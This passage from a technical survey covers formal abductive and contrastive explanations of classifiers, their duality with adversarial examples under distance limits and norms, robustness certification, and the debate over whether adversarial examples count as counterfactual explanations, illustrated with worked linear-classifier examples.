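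- there are some patrons, and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes;
- it is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes.

It has three counterexamples:

- the estimated wait is over 60 minutes;
- it is not the weekend, and the number of patrons is not "some" (the restaurant is empty or full);
- the number of patrons is not "some", and the restaurant is in the top price band.

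Each explanation conflicts with each counterexample on at least one feature. The weekend explanation, for instance, conflicts with the last counterexample on price.

A counterexample is much stronger than a CXp, because every input that matches a counterexample gets another class, while a CXp needs only one input that changes class. For a customer at an expensive restaurant on a weekday, with some patrons and an estimated wait of under ten minutes, the rules predict "wait". If the restaurant were full and nothing else changed, they would predict "leave", so the number of patrons is a CXp by itself. A full restaurant is not a counterexample, though, because the rules still predict "wait" for a cheaper restaurant that is full at the weekend and has a short wait. The CXp depends on the values that stay fixed, in this case the weekday and the high price.

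The absolute explanations that match an input are exactly its AXps when there is no distance limit. Only the explanation about patrons and waiting time matches this customer, so the AXp is {patrons, estimated wait}. The features on which a counterexample differs from the input form a weak CXp, since changing them to the counterexample's values forces another class. Here the first counterexample differs from the customer's situation on the estimated wait, and the other two differ on patrons. The CXps are {estimated wait} and {patrons}, and the AXp contains a feature from each.

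Ignatiev and colleagues add that a full list of either explanations or counterexamples is enough to compute the other, by finding the minimal sets that break everything on the list. With three or more classes, this needs a small correction, because their definition requires a counterexample to force one particular other class. Suppose a classifier gives class c when x1 = 1, and class a or b, depending on x2, when x1 = 0. The only explanation of c is x1 = 1, and the smallest set that breaks it is x1 = 0. This value rules out c but forces neither a nor b, so it does not meet their definition. The computation works if a counterexample only has to rule out c, which is also how they describe counterexamples in logical terms.

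### A test on handwritten digits

To illustrate the theorem, Ignatiev and colleagues trained neural networks on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits to distinguish 5s from 6s, which look similar. They made every pixel either black or white. To avoid a very large number of explanations, they let only the pixels in a small patch vary. They chose the patches by hand, picking pixels likely to be crucial to the decision. The patch had 20 pixels on an image of a 5 and 7 pixels on an image of a 6.

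For the 5, the program found 20 explanations of one pixel each and one counterexample. Keeping any one pixel in the patch black guaranteed the answer "5", whatever the colours of the other 19, while making all 20 white changed the answer to "6". For the 6, it found seven one-pixel explanations and one counterexample. Keeping any one of those seven pixels white guaranteed the answer "6", and making all seven black changed it to "5".

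So of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to colour the larger patch, exactly one changed the network's decision. Trying colourings at random would almost never have found it. For the smaller patch, one colouring in 128 changed the decision.

The experiment showed that a program could list every explanation and counterexample for patches of this size. It could not test the duality, which is a theorem, though a mismatch between the two lists would have revealed a bug in the program. Both results have the simplest possible form, with one counterexample and one explanation opposing each of its pixels, so they give little idea of what the lists look like when explanations overlap.

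The explanations were also less general than the word "absolute" suggests. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the guarantee for the 5 held only for images that matched it in all 764 pixels outside the patch. Two images with hand-picked patches don't show that one pixel is often enough to determine the classifier's decision, or that listing all the explanations is feasible for a whole image.

### From all inputs to one instance, and then to a ball

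*From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (2020) proved the duality for a single instance. Ignatiev and colleagues wrote the instance v as a list of statements "xi = vi", one for each feature, and added the statement "the class is not c". These statements cannot all be true, because v has class c.

An AXp is a subset-minimal group of feature statements that contradicts "the class is not c". A CXp is a subset-minimal group whose removal makes the remaining statements consistent. Logicians already knew that these two kinds of groups are minimal hitting sets of each other in any inconsistent collection of statements, so the theorem about explanations followed directly. The result goes back to Reiter (1987), who proved in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* that the possible diagnoses of a faulty system are the minimal hitting sets of the sets of components that cannot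 all be working.

Recasting the problem this way let researchers use existing algorithms for inconsistent statements to find explanations. In a later summary of their paper, Ignatiev and colleagues report that Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also used the duality in 2021 to prove that, for decision trees, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a given feature belongs to some explanation.

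Neither version had a distance limit. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest that progress in testing robustness had not carried over to explanation because adversarial examples depend on a distance, while formal explanations were defined only by sets of features. The 2019 theorem could not simply be restricted to a ball, because its explanations are not tied to a particular input. Once explanations were tied to an instance, distance could be measured from it, and in 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva proved the duality inside the ball by essentially the argument given above.

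Part of the idea was already in use for bounded changes. La Malfa and colleagues applied it to texts in 2021. A counterexample here is an altered text, within the permitted limits, that receives another class. An explanation must hit every counterexample, meaning that it includes at least one of the words the counterexample changes, so they chose as candidates the sets of words with the lowest total weight that hit all the counterexamples found so far. Izza and colleagues also acknowledge earlier work that established hitting-set duality for explanations under constraints on the inputs.

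A ball is one such constraint. The proof requires only that the AXp and CXp conditions range over the same set of inputs, so the duality would still hold if the ball also excluded impossible inputs, such as a negative number of years in work.

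## Calculations showing how the distance and the norm change the explanation

Explanations match adversarial examples whatever the radius and norm, but the features in an explanation depend on both. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the explanations at any radius.

### When freed features can change a linear classifier's decision

A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight wi and adding up the results and a constant. It gives class 1 when the score is above 0. Suppose the input v has a positive score m, called its margin. The class changes only if the score falls by at least m.

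Let S be the set of free features. If feature i moves by di, the score changes by wi × di. How far the score can fall depends on how the norm limits the moves:

- Under ℓ∞, every feature can move by ε whatever the others do. Each free feature can lower the score by ε|wi|, so together they can lower it by ε times the sum of |wi| over S.
- Under ℓ2, the squares of the moves add up to at most ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the greatest fall is ε times the square root of the sum of wi² over S. The features achieve it by moving in proportion to their weights.
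- Under ℓ1, the sizes of the moves add up to at most ε. The score falls most if all the movement goes to the feature with the largest weight, so the greatest fall is ε times the largest |wi| in S.

S is a weak CXp if the greatest fall is at least m. Otherwise, the features outside S form a weak AXp.

The ℓ∞ formula also works for some nonlinear models, such as the simplest neural additive models, in which each small network takes a single feature. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* replaces ε|wi| with the largest fall in a network's output within the ball, and compares the sum of these falls with the margin. This test is exact under ℓ∞ because all the free features can take their worst values at once.

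In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use this independence to find minimum-size AXps. They prove that the class stays guaranteed if we swap a fixed feature for a free one that could lower the score further. We can therefore find a minimum-size AXp by fixing the features that could lower the score most. In the four-feature classifier with ε = 1, if we fix only feature 1, the others can still lower the score by 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is more than the margin of 5. Fixing feature 2 as well reduces this to 3, so {1,2} is a minimum-size AXp.

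### The four-feature classifier at different radii

The four-feature classifier has weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Under ℓ∞, a set of features is a weak CXp when its weights add up to at least 5/ε.

| Radius ε (ℓ∞) | Sum of weights needed | CXps | AXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.5 | none | the empty set |
| 0.5 | 10 | {1,2,3,4} | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| 1 | 5 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3,4} |
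| 2 | 2.5 | {1}, {2}, {3,4} | {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} |
| 5 | 1 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | {1,2,3,4} |

At ε = 0.5, the class changes only if all four features fall together, so fixing any one of them is enough to keep it unchanged. Feature 4, with a weight of 1, is as good an explanation as feature 1, with a weight of 4. At ε = 5, each feature can change the class alone, so the AXp contains all four, as it does with no distance limit. Differences in weight affect the explanations only at radii between these extremes. At ε = 2, for example, every AXp contains features 1 and 2 and one of features 3 and 4.

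### The same radius under different norms

The norm matters as much as the radius. These are the AXps at two of the radii:

| Radius ε | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3,4} | {1}, {2} | the empty set |
| 2 | {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} | {1,2} | {1,2} |

Under ℓ2 with ε = 1, the only CXp is {1,2}. Its weights give √(16 + 9) = 5, which equals the margin, and the adversarial example is (0.2, 0.4, 1, 1). Any set missing feature 1 or feature 2 falls short of the margin. The largest value for such a set is √21, or about 4.6, from {1,3,4}. Fixing either feature 1 or feature 2 therefore guarantees the class.

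Under ℓ1 with ε = 1, no adversarial example exists, because the largest weight, 4, is less than m. For a linear classifier under ℓ1, freeing a group of features can change the score no more than freeing only the feature in the group with the largest weight. Every CXp is therefore a single feature, and the only AXp contains every feature whose weight is at least m/ε in size. These explanations cannot show that several features could change the class together under ℓ∞.

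A radius means little without its norm, because a radius of 1 permits much more change under ℓ∞ than under ℓ1, and the gap widens with the number of features. In an image of 784 pixels, changing every pixel value by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 under ℓ∞, 2.8 under ℓ2 and 78.4 under ℓ1.

The explanations also depend on the units. If we record feature 4 in units a tenth of the size, its value at v becomes 10 and its weight 0.1, and the classifier makes the same decisions as before. But an ℓ∞ radius of 1 now lets feature 4 lower the score by only 0.1, so {1,4} is no longer a CXp and the AXp {2,3,4} shrinks to {2,3}. Researchers often rescale all features to a common range first. This makes the choice of units less arbitrary, but it is itself a decision about which changes in different features count as equal.

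### What persists as the ball grows

Consider two sets of permitted inputs, A and B, with A inside B and v in both.

- Any weak CXp for A is a weak CXp for B, because the point that changes the class is still permitted.
- Any weak AXp for B is a weak AXp for A, because a guarantee that covers all of B covers every point in A.

Izza and colleagues showed this for balls A and B with the same norm and different radii. A weak CXp remains a weak CXp as ε grows, and a weak AXp remains a weak AXp as ε shrinks. The argument also applies to two norms at the same radius, since the ℓ1-ball lies inside the ℓ2-ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞-ball.

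A subset-minimal CXp may stop being minimal when the radius grows. Izza and colleagues give an example with two features that can each be 0, 0.5 or 1. The classifier gives class 0 at (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and class 1 everywhere else. Take the input (1, 1) and the ℓ∞ norm. At a radius of 0.5, the only adversarial example is (0.5, 0.5), so the CXp is {1, 2}. At a radius of 1, the ball also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), so {1} and {2} are CXps. The set {1, 2} is still a weak CXp, but it is no longer minimal because changing either feature alone can change the class.

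Their other example shows that an AXp can disappear. It has three features, the input (1,1,1) and the ℓ1 norm. The classifier gives class 0 at only four points: (0.5, 0.5, 1), (1, 0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −0.5). At a radius of 1, only the first two points are in the ball, so the CXps are {1,2} and {2,3}, and the AXps are {2} and {1,3}. At a radius of 1.5, all four points are in the ball, so changing feature 1 or feature 3 alone can change the class. The only AXp is then {1,3}, and feature 2, which was enough on its own at a radius of 1, no longer appears in any explanation.

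In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva wrote that the number of distance-restricted AXps never falls as the distance grows. The four-feature classifier is a counterexample, with four AXps at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, three at 1, two at 2 and one at 5. The two-feature example above, an early version of which appeared in the same paper, is another. Its AXps are {1} and {2} at a radius of 0.5, but only {1,2} at a radius of 1. The paper proved a different claim, that weak CXps persist as the distance grows.

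Izza and colleagues, including both of those authors, restated the sentence in 2024 for weak AXps and weak CXps. The new version is correct for weak CXps but wrong for weak AXps, as their own proposition implies. A set of features is a weak AXp exactly when the remaining features are not a weak CXp, so with n features the numbers of weak AXps and weak CXps add up to 2^n, which is 16 for the four-feature classifier. As the radius increases from 0.5 to 1, 2 and 5, the number of weak CXps rises from 1 to 9, 13 and 15, while the number of weak AXps falls from 15 to 7, 3 and 1.

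As the radius grows, the size of the smallest AXp never decreases, because any weak AXp at the larger radius is also a weak AXp at the smaller one. Likewise, the size of the smallest CXp never increases. A program that only looks for subset-minimal sets need not follow this pattern. For the four-feature classifier, it could return {2,3,4} at an ℓ∞ radius of 1 and the smaller set {1,2} at 1.25.

### A limit on the number of changed features

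Under ℓ0, CXps do persist. If at most k features may change, the CXps are exactly the unrestricted CXps with k features or fewer.

To prove this, first let Y be an unrestricted CXp with at most k features. Some point with a different class differs from v only on Y, so it lies in the ball, and Y is a weak CXp there. No proper subset of Y is a weak CXp in the ball, because that subset would also be a weak CXp without the distance limit, and Y would not be minimal. So Y is a CXp in the ball.

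Conversely, let Y be a CXp in the ball. Some adversarial example changes exactly the features in Y, so Y has at most k features. Suppose that, without the distance limit, changing only the features in a proper subset of Y could change the class. The resulting point would differ from the input in fewer than k features, so it would be in the ball, which contradicts the minimality of Y.

In the earlier example about reading or skipping a text, the CXps are {length} and {author, thread}. If only one feature may change, {length} is the only CXp and also the only AXp. If two may change, both sets are CXps, and every AXp contains length and a second feature.

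An ℓ0 limit does not restrict how far a feature moves. In the four-feature classifier with unbounded features, even k = 1 gives the same unhelpful AXp as no limit, because any single feature can change the class if it moves far enough.

### Choosing a radius

An AXp guarantees nothing outside its ball, so someone has to choose the ball's size. If the ball is too small, the explanation is empty, and if it is too large, the explanation may include every feature. Huang and Marques-Silva say only that the choice depends on how many inputs the explanation should cover or how much robustness is wanted for the instance.

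Researchers also choose the radius partly for convenience in experiments. Bassan and colleagues used a radius of 0.5 by default but 0.01 for a breast cancer dataset, to get an interesting comparison with other methods. They also left out inputs with trivial explanations, such as those that contained every feature. On the breast cancer data, the average explanation grew from 4 features at a radius of 0.01 to almost 10 at 0.5. Choosing the radius this way is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but a person who receives an explanation of a diagnosis needs a better reason for the radius, such as the known error of the measuring instruments.

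One answer is to report several radii. As the radius grows, a set of features may become a weak CXp, and it then stays one, so each set changes status at most once. With n features, the explanations can therefore change at no more than 2^n − 1 radii. Izza and Marques-Silva raise the question of how to find them. For the two-feature classifier from their paper, described earlier, the AXp at the input (0,1) changes only once, at a radius of about 0.695. It is empty below that radius and {1} at and above it.

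For the four-feature classifier under ℓ∞ there are ten such radii: 5/10, 5/9, 5/8 and so on up to 5. For an image the list would be far too long to compute or read. It takes less computation to choose one AXp and find how far its guarantee extends. Since a weak AXp that fails at one radius fails at every larger one, a program can find the limit by binary search. Of the three AXps at ε = 1, {1,2} holds at every radius below 5/3, or about 1.67, while {1,3} and {2,3,4} both fail at 1.25, which is a reason to prefer {1,2}.

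### Impossible inputs inside the ball

Even a well-chosen ball can contain inputs that never occur, such as a 30-year-old with 29 years of work experience, because its definition doesn't account for relations between features. If the classifier changes its decision at such an input, a CXp can describe a change that nobody could make, and an AXp can include features only because fixing them rules out that change.

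*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) adds background knowledge to both definitions. If φ is a formula true of every possible input, an AXp must guarantee the class only for inputs that satisfy φ, and a CXp must change the class at an input that satisfies φ. Existing algorithms can search for these explanations without modification.

Suppose that no feature of the four-feature classifier can be negative. Each feature can then fall only from 1 to 0, so the explanations at every ℓ∞ radius above 1 are the same as at ε = 1. Even with no distance limit, the AXps are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3,4}, so no radius has to be chosen. Without the constraint, the only AXp with no distance limit was the whole input.

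Constraints can also connect features. Suppose features 1 and 2 record the same quantity, so x1 = x2 in every possible input. Fixing one then fixes the other. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1, the only CXp is {1,2}, because features 3 and 4 can lower the score by only 3. The AXps are {1} and {2}.

A constraint shrinks the set of permitted inputs, so the persistence argument applies again. Every AXp found without the constraint contains an AXp that holds with it, and every CXp found with the constraint contains a CXp that holds without it. This fits the experimental results Marques-Silva reports, in which constraints led to smaller AXps and larger CXps.

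Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant AXps. They discard these by comparing the coverage of each explanation, which is the set of instances it explains. When x1 always equals x2, the AXps {1} and {2} have the same coverage, so one of them is redundant.

But the constraints are usually unknown, and Marques-Silva considers inferring them a major obstacle. A rule learned from data may also be wrong. If it excludes an input that later occurs, the explanation's guarantee does not cover that input.

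A simpler option is to limit each feature to the range seen in the training data. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* tries this on heart disease data, where the average explanation grows from 29% of the features at a radius of 0.1 to 61% over the full range. These limits rule out impossible values for a single feature, but they would still allow the 30-year-old with 29 years of experience.

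### Objections to claims of robustness

Impossible inputs also matter in a dispute about what robustness tools can prove. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva argue that no useful classifier can fully meet current definitions of robustness.

A classifier is globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other have the same class. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that no classifier with real-valued features and at least two classes meets this definition, however small ε is. A straight line between two inputs with different classes can be divided into steps no longer than ε. If no step changed the class, the two ends would have the same class, so at least one step must join two inputs with different classes.

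That line also contains a point where local robustness fails at every radius. Their example is a classifier with one feature, trained on five points, that changes class at about x1 = 0.6946. The closest training point is 0.7, so someone who checked only the training points would call the classifier robust at any radius below about 0.0054. At the boundary point, however, it is not robust at any radius.

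They follow earlier work in calling a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the class is constant in some set around that input. Such a guarantee is also impossible at a boundary point, because no ball around that point has a constant class.

Global robustness also fails for categorical features at any ℓ0 radius of 1 or more. If we turn an input of one class into an input of another class by changing one feature at a time, at least one of those changes must alter the class.

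To show that such failures are easy to find, Izza and Marques-Silva tested 13 binarized neural networks, which are simplified networks whose units output only two values. Eight classified handwritten digits and five classified small colour photographs. The program made two copies of each network and searched for two nearby inputs that the network classified differently. It found a pair for every network, under both ℓ0 and ℓ∞, usually within a few seconds and always in under three minutes. The theorem had already guaranteed that such pairs exist, so the experiment's new result was how quickly they can be found. The search covered every possible arrangement of pixels, so the inputs need not look like digits or photographs.

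From these results, they conclude that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be, and that reports of robust networks in the annual verification competition are necessarily incorrect. This conclusion is too strong, because a verifier in the competition checks a ball around a particular input, and its proof is correct for that ball whatever happens elsewhere. For the four-feature classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, local robustness fails at inputs with scores above −4 and up to 4, but holds at (1,1,1,1), where the score is 5. The objection is valid against anyone who tests a sample of inputs and then calls the classifier robust in general.

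Several researchers have changed the global definition so that a classifier can meet it. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add a class that means "cannot certify" and require only that no two inputs within ε of each other have different ordinary classes. Inputs in the extra class then separate the regions of the ordinary classes.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires robustness only where the network's score for its chosen class exceeds the next-highest score by at least δ, and looks for the smallest δ for which this requirement holds. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) similarly allows the class to change where the network's confidence is low. Inputs near a boundary therefore get no guarantee, although they may be the ones people most want to check.

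Another approach considers only realistic inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses a generative model, a program that turns random noise into images. It requires that, with high probability, the classifier still labels every resulting image correctly when the noise changes by up to ε. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that a distribution inferred from a tiny fraction of all inputs may be wrong, and that an unlikely input is still possible.

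They are more open to explicit constraints, which they say explanation researchers had studied but robustness researchers had not. Constraints could make global robustness achievable in some cases, because the straight line between two inputs may pass through impossible ones. The proof against global robustness fails if possible inputs of different classes are always more than ε apart.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging schemes for certifying robustness, and that claims of "guaranteed" robustness may create security risks because of what they lead users to expect. A distance-restricted AXp could mislead users in the same way if it were given without its radius and norm.

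### Abductive explanations as partial certificates

When local robustness fails, a verifier returns an adversarial example but doesn't show how much of the input caused the failure. An AXp is a partial certificate of robustness, because changing only the features outside it cannot produce an adversarial example.

Fixing features also extends the radius that a verifier can certify. For the four-feature classifier under ℓ∞:

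| Fixed features | Class 1 guaranteed at every radius below |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| 1 and 2 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 |

A partial certificate can exist even where ordinary certification is impossible. In the two-feature classifier from *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, the input with x1 = 0.69459459 and x2 = 1 lies on the boundary between the classes, so the classifier isn't locally robust there at any radius. But the AXp is {1}, which means that no change to x2 can alter the class while x1 is fixed. The four-feature classifier has no partial certificate on its boundary. Changing any one feature there can change the class at any positive radius, so the AXp contains all four.

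The certificate doesn't require subset-minimality, so a weak AXp is equally valid. A program can therefore produce partial certificates even when a verifier sometimes stops without an answer, by keeping fixed any feature it fails to prove safe to free.

A more serious limitation is that the fixed features must keep their exact values. In the four-feature classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 1, fixing features 1 and 2 keeps the score at 2 or more. If features 1 and 2 each fall by 0.3, they lower the score by another 2.1, and the class can change. Requiring an exact value is natural for a category or for a field that an attacker cannot edit, but it is much less realistic for sensor readings, which all vary a little. A verifier could allow for this by giving the fixed features a small radius of their own, but it would then prove a stronger condition than the one that defines an AXp.

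## Arguments over whether an adversarial example counts as an explanation

Contrastive explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent in that they identify the same changes of class, but this doesn't settle whether such a change explains anything to a person. Researchers disagree about that partly because they use the same words in different senses, and partly because they make different claims about classifiers and people.

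### One optimisation problem, two uses

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to explain automated decisions without describing how the model works. A counterfactual explanation gives an input close to the person's own that would have produced a different output, for example: "If your income had been £45,000, the bank would have offered you a loan." To find one, they look for the input x′ that minimises

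λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's numerical output for the new input x′, and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalizes the difference between f(x′) and y′, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the distance. A program solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

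In the four-feature classifier, let y′ be a score of 0 and d the ℓ1 distance. The best solution then changes only x1. With λ = 1, the best x1 is about −0.219 and the score is 0.125. With λ = 100, x1 is about −0.2497 and the score is 0.00125. As λ grows, the solution approaches the boundary at x1 = −0.25 but never reaches it, so in practice one aims slightly past the boundary or accepts a point just short of it.

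The formula is almost the same as the weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues minimised in 2013 to attack image classifiers, c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), where r is the change to the image and l is the class the attacker wants. Their weight c multiplies the distance instead of the penalty, so lowering c has the same effect as raising λ. They describe searching for the smallest c that works, but this must be a slip, since a smaller c allows a larger change to the image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, correctly restate the aim as finding the c that gives the nearest adversarial example.

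Wachter and colleagues called the smallest perturbation that changes an input's predicted class "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two practical differences between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Attacks usually make small changes to many features, while a useful explanation changes only a few. Adversarial images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a counterfactual should describe a possible world.

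Their experiment shows how much the choice of distance matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes to these inputs would give each of five students an average prediction. With the squared Euclidean distance, and race limited to its two recorded values, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another needed −1.6. They then switched to an ℓ1 distance that divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies. The earlier grades now stayed the same for all five students, and those two needed only a change in exam score, from 18.3 to 34.9 for the first and from 48 to 32.4 for the second.

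### Whether the new class has to be wrong

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ even though the same program can find both. Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as a closest input with a different class, whether or not that class is correct, and an adversarial example as an input that lies within ε of the original, has a different class and is misclassified, usually as judged by human experts.

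The main argument for distinguishing counterfactuals from adversarial examples uses a hypothetical image classifier that is always right. This classifier still has counterfactuals, since the nearest image to a given 3 that it classifies differently might be a real 9. But it has no adversarial examples, because it never misclassifies an image.

Under the formal definition used for the equivalence, which ignores the true label, that 9 is an adversarial example if it lies within ε of the 3. The two definitions compare as follows for altered images inside the ball:

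| Original image | Altered image | Adversarial by the formal definition? | By Freiesleben's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 3, classified as 3 | still a 3, classified as 9 | yes | yes |
| a 3, classified as 3 | now a real 9, classified as 9 | yes | no |
| a 7, classified as 1 | still a 7, classified as 7 | yes | no |
| a 3, classified as 3 | no recognisable digit, classified as 9 | yes | no, as it has no true label |
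| a 3, classified as 3 | now a real 9, classified as 3 | no | no |

Every adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense is also one in the formal sense, so the features it changes form a weak CXp. The reverse is not true, because a CXp guarantees a change of class but not a mistake. The two sides disagree about what "adversarial example" means, but they can agree on which inputs are in the ball, what class each one gets and whether that class is right.

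The word still matters to people who test robustness. Even a perfect classifier fails a robustness query near a real boundary between classes, so a failed query doesn't prove that the classifier is at fault. Freiesleben therefore warns against using counterfactuals to measure robustness on tabular data. The last row of the table shows a mistake that neither definition covers and that a verifier would count in the classifier's favour.

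Freiesleben's definition is hard to apply in practice because, as the paper acknowledges, true labels are often expensive or unknown. For some decisions they may not exist. Browne and Swift point out in *Semantics and explanation* that when a model decides who gets a loan or bail, there is no independent fact to check the decision against. Freiesleben suggests replacing the true label with causal knowledge, so that an adversarial example would be a small change to causally irrelevant features that still alters the decision. This requires at least part of a causal model, which may make little sense for pixels.

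Other researchers use different criteria to separate adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) use the size of the change and explicitly reject misclassification as the test. They follow a search from the original input towards the target class, and they treat a point as an adversarial example if it is the furthest one at which every feature has moved by less than ε. That point may not have changed class yet, so it may not be adversarial by either definition in the table. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) distinguishes the two by purpose, with adversarial examples meant for harming a model and counterfactual examples for understanding it. Freiesleben had already objected to definitions based on purpose, because an applicant may want an explanation in order to deceive the bank, and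 an engineer may use an attack to understand a model.

### How close a counterfactual has to be

The second difference in Freiesleben's account is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Attackers may even prefer an example that is further away, since those further past the decision boundary tend to work on more models.

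Counterfactuals are held to a strict standard because one that changes the input more than necessary can include changes that had no effect on the decision. Suppose a higher salary would have been enough to get a loan, but the explanation presents an applicant with a higher salary and a different gender. Gender then looks like a cause of the rejection even if the model ignores it.

Choosing the nearest input doesn't always prevent this. For example, the four-feature classifier could have a fifth feature with weight 0, set to 1 in the input. Under ℓ∞, a nearest input of class 0 is then (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1), but (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.3) is equally near, because ℓ∞ counts only the largest change. The second input changes the fifth feature, which has no effect on the class. Subset-minimality excludes that feature under every norm, so a CXp addresses Freiesleben's concern better than a nearest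 input does.

### Features that mean something to a person

Given the equivalence, Browne and Swift ask why counterfactual explanations seem to explain a decision while adversarial examples are baffling. They reject both differences that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

Some researchers argue that changing only a few features isn't enough to make an adversarial example an explanation. Attacks that alter a single pixel can make a network misclassify most images, and these changes are sparse and visible but explain nothing. The researchers also doubt that adversarial images can't occur in the real world. Such images have fooled classifiers after being printed and photographed with poor cameras, and somebody might plant them deliberately.

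Their own answer is that income and exam results, unlike the redness of one pixel, mean something to the person who receives the explanation. A counterfactual about income can make sense even when it reveals a bad reason for a decision. They suggest explaining image networks through internal units that match human concepts. In their invented example, an image would have been labelled "car" instead of "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. When they wrote in 2020, researchers had found a unit for sports balls, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

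Freiesleben replies that the kind of feature changed can't define the difference between an adversarial example and a counterfactual explanation. Researchers have built attacks on tabular data by altering features that experts consider irrelevant, such as the number of pets on a loan application. Everyone understands what a pet is, but changing the number still looks like a trick. Others have produced image counterfactuals that seem meaningful without using higher-level concepts.

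Browne and Swift's claim is more convincing as a condition for explaining something than as a definition of an adversarial example. People learn little from a list of features they can't interpret, even when the list is a CXp. The proof of equivalence applies equally to features such as pixels and incomes.

### When explanation methods and attacks return the same input

Methods that solve the same optimisation problem could still produce different results, since each has its own penalty, distance and search procedure. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) compared the results for three pairs of methods.

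The first two pairs compare the method of Wachter and colleagues with two attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack adds a penalty that disappears once the class has changed. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps to its boundary. For a linear score f with weights w and the ℓ2 distance, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived the change each method makes when it raises a negative score:

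- Wachter and colleagues' method adds w × (s − f(x))/(λ + ‖w‖²), where s is the target score and λ now multiplies the distance.
- Carlini and Wagner's attack adds w × c, where c multiplies the penalty.
- DeepFool adds w × (−f(x))/‖w‖².

All three move the input in the direction of w and differ only in how far. They reach the same point if the target score is 0, λ shrinks towards 0 and c equals −f(x)/‖w‖². The result depends less on the exact value of c than the paper suggests, because with any larger c the exact minimum stays on the boundary, where the penalty is already zero.

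In the four-feature classifier, where the score has to fall, ‖w‖² is 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30 and each method subtracts w × 5/30. The result is (1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6), which has a score of 0. For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper limits on how far apart the methods' results can be, and these limits are smaller for inputs closer to the boundary.

The third pair is C-CHVAE, an explanation method, and NAE ("natural adversarial example"), an attack. Both search a compressed representation of the data, and a decoder network turns each point in it back into an input that should resemble real data. If both methods use the same compressed representation and decoder, and every feature may change, their optimisation problems are identical, though the searches may still stop at different points. If they succeed at radii r1 and r2 in the compressed space, the resulting inputs are at most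 L(r1 + r2) apart, where L limits how quickly the decoder's output can change.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the pairs on three datasets: census records of 48,842 people, used to predict income; records of 10,000 criminal defendants, used to predict bail; and 1,000 German credit applications. They trained a logistic regression model and a small neural network on each. To compare two methods, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.

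| Methods compared | Average agreement across datasets and models |
|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method with the two direct attacks | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| C-CHVAE with NAE | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| A direct method with one that searches the compressed space | 0.44 to 0.86 |

An explanation method agreed more with an attack of the same type than with one of the other type. Agreement depended more on whether the search stayed close to realistic data than on whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

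The experiment's design made some of this agreement likely. C-CHVAE and NAE used the same decoder, and all features could change, including age. Using the ℓ2 distance also removed a difference that Wachter and colleagues had emphasised, as they recommended a weighted ℓ1 distance because it tends to change few features. The results show that the methods can coincide under common settings, but not that every counterfactual explanation resembles an attack.

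Freiesleben expected the two fields to merge as their uses overlapped, and some recent work fits that prediction. *ATEX-CF* (2026), for example, explains classifiers that work on networks of linked items, using attack strategies to choose which links to add.

### Explaining the model

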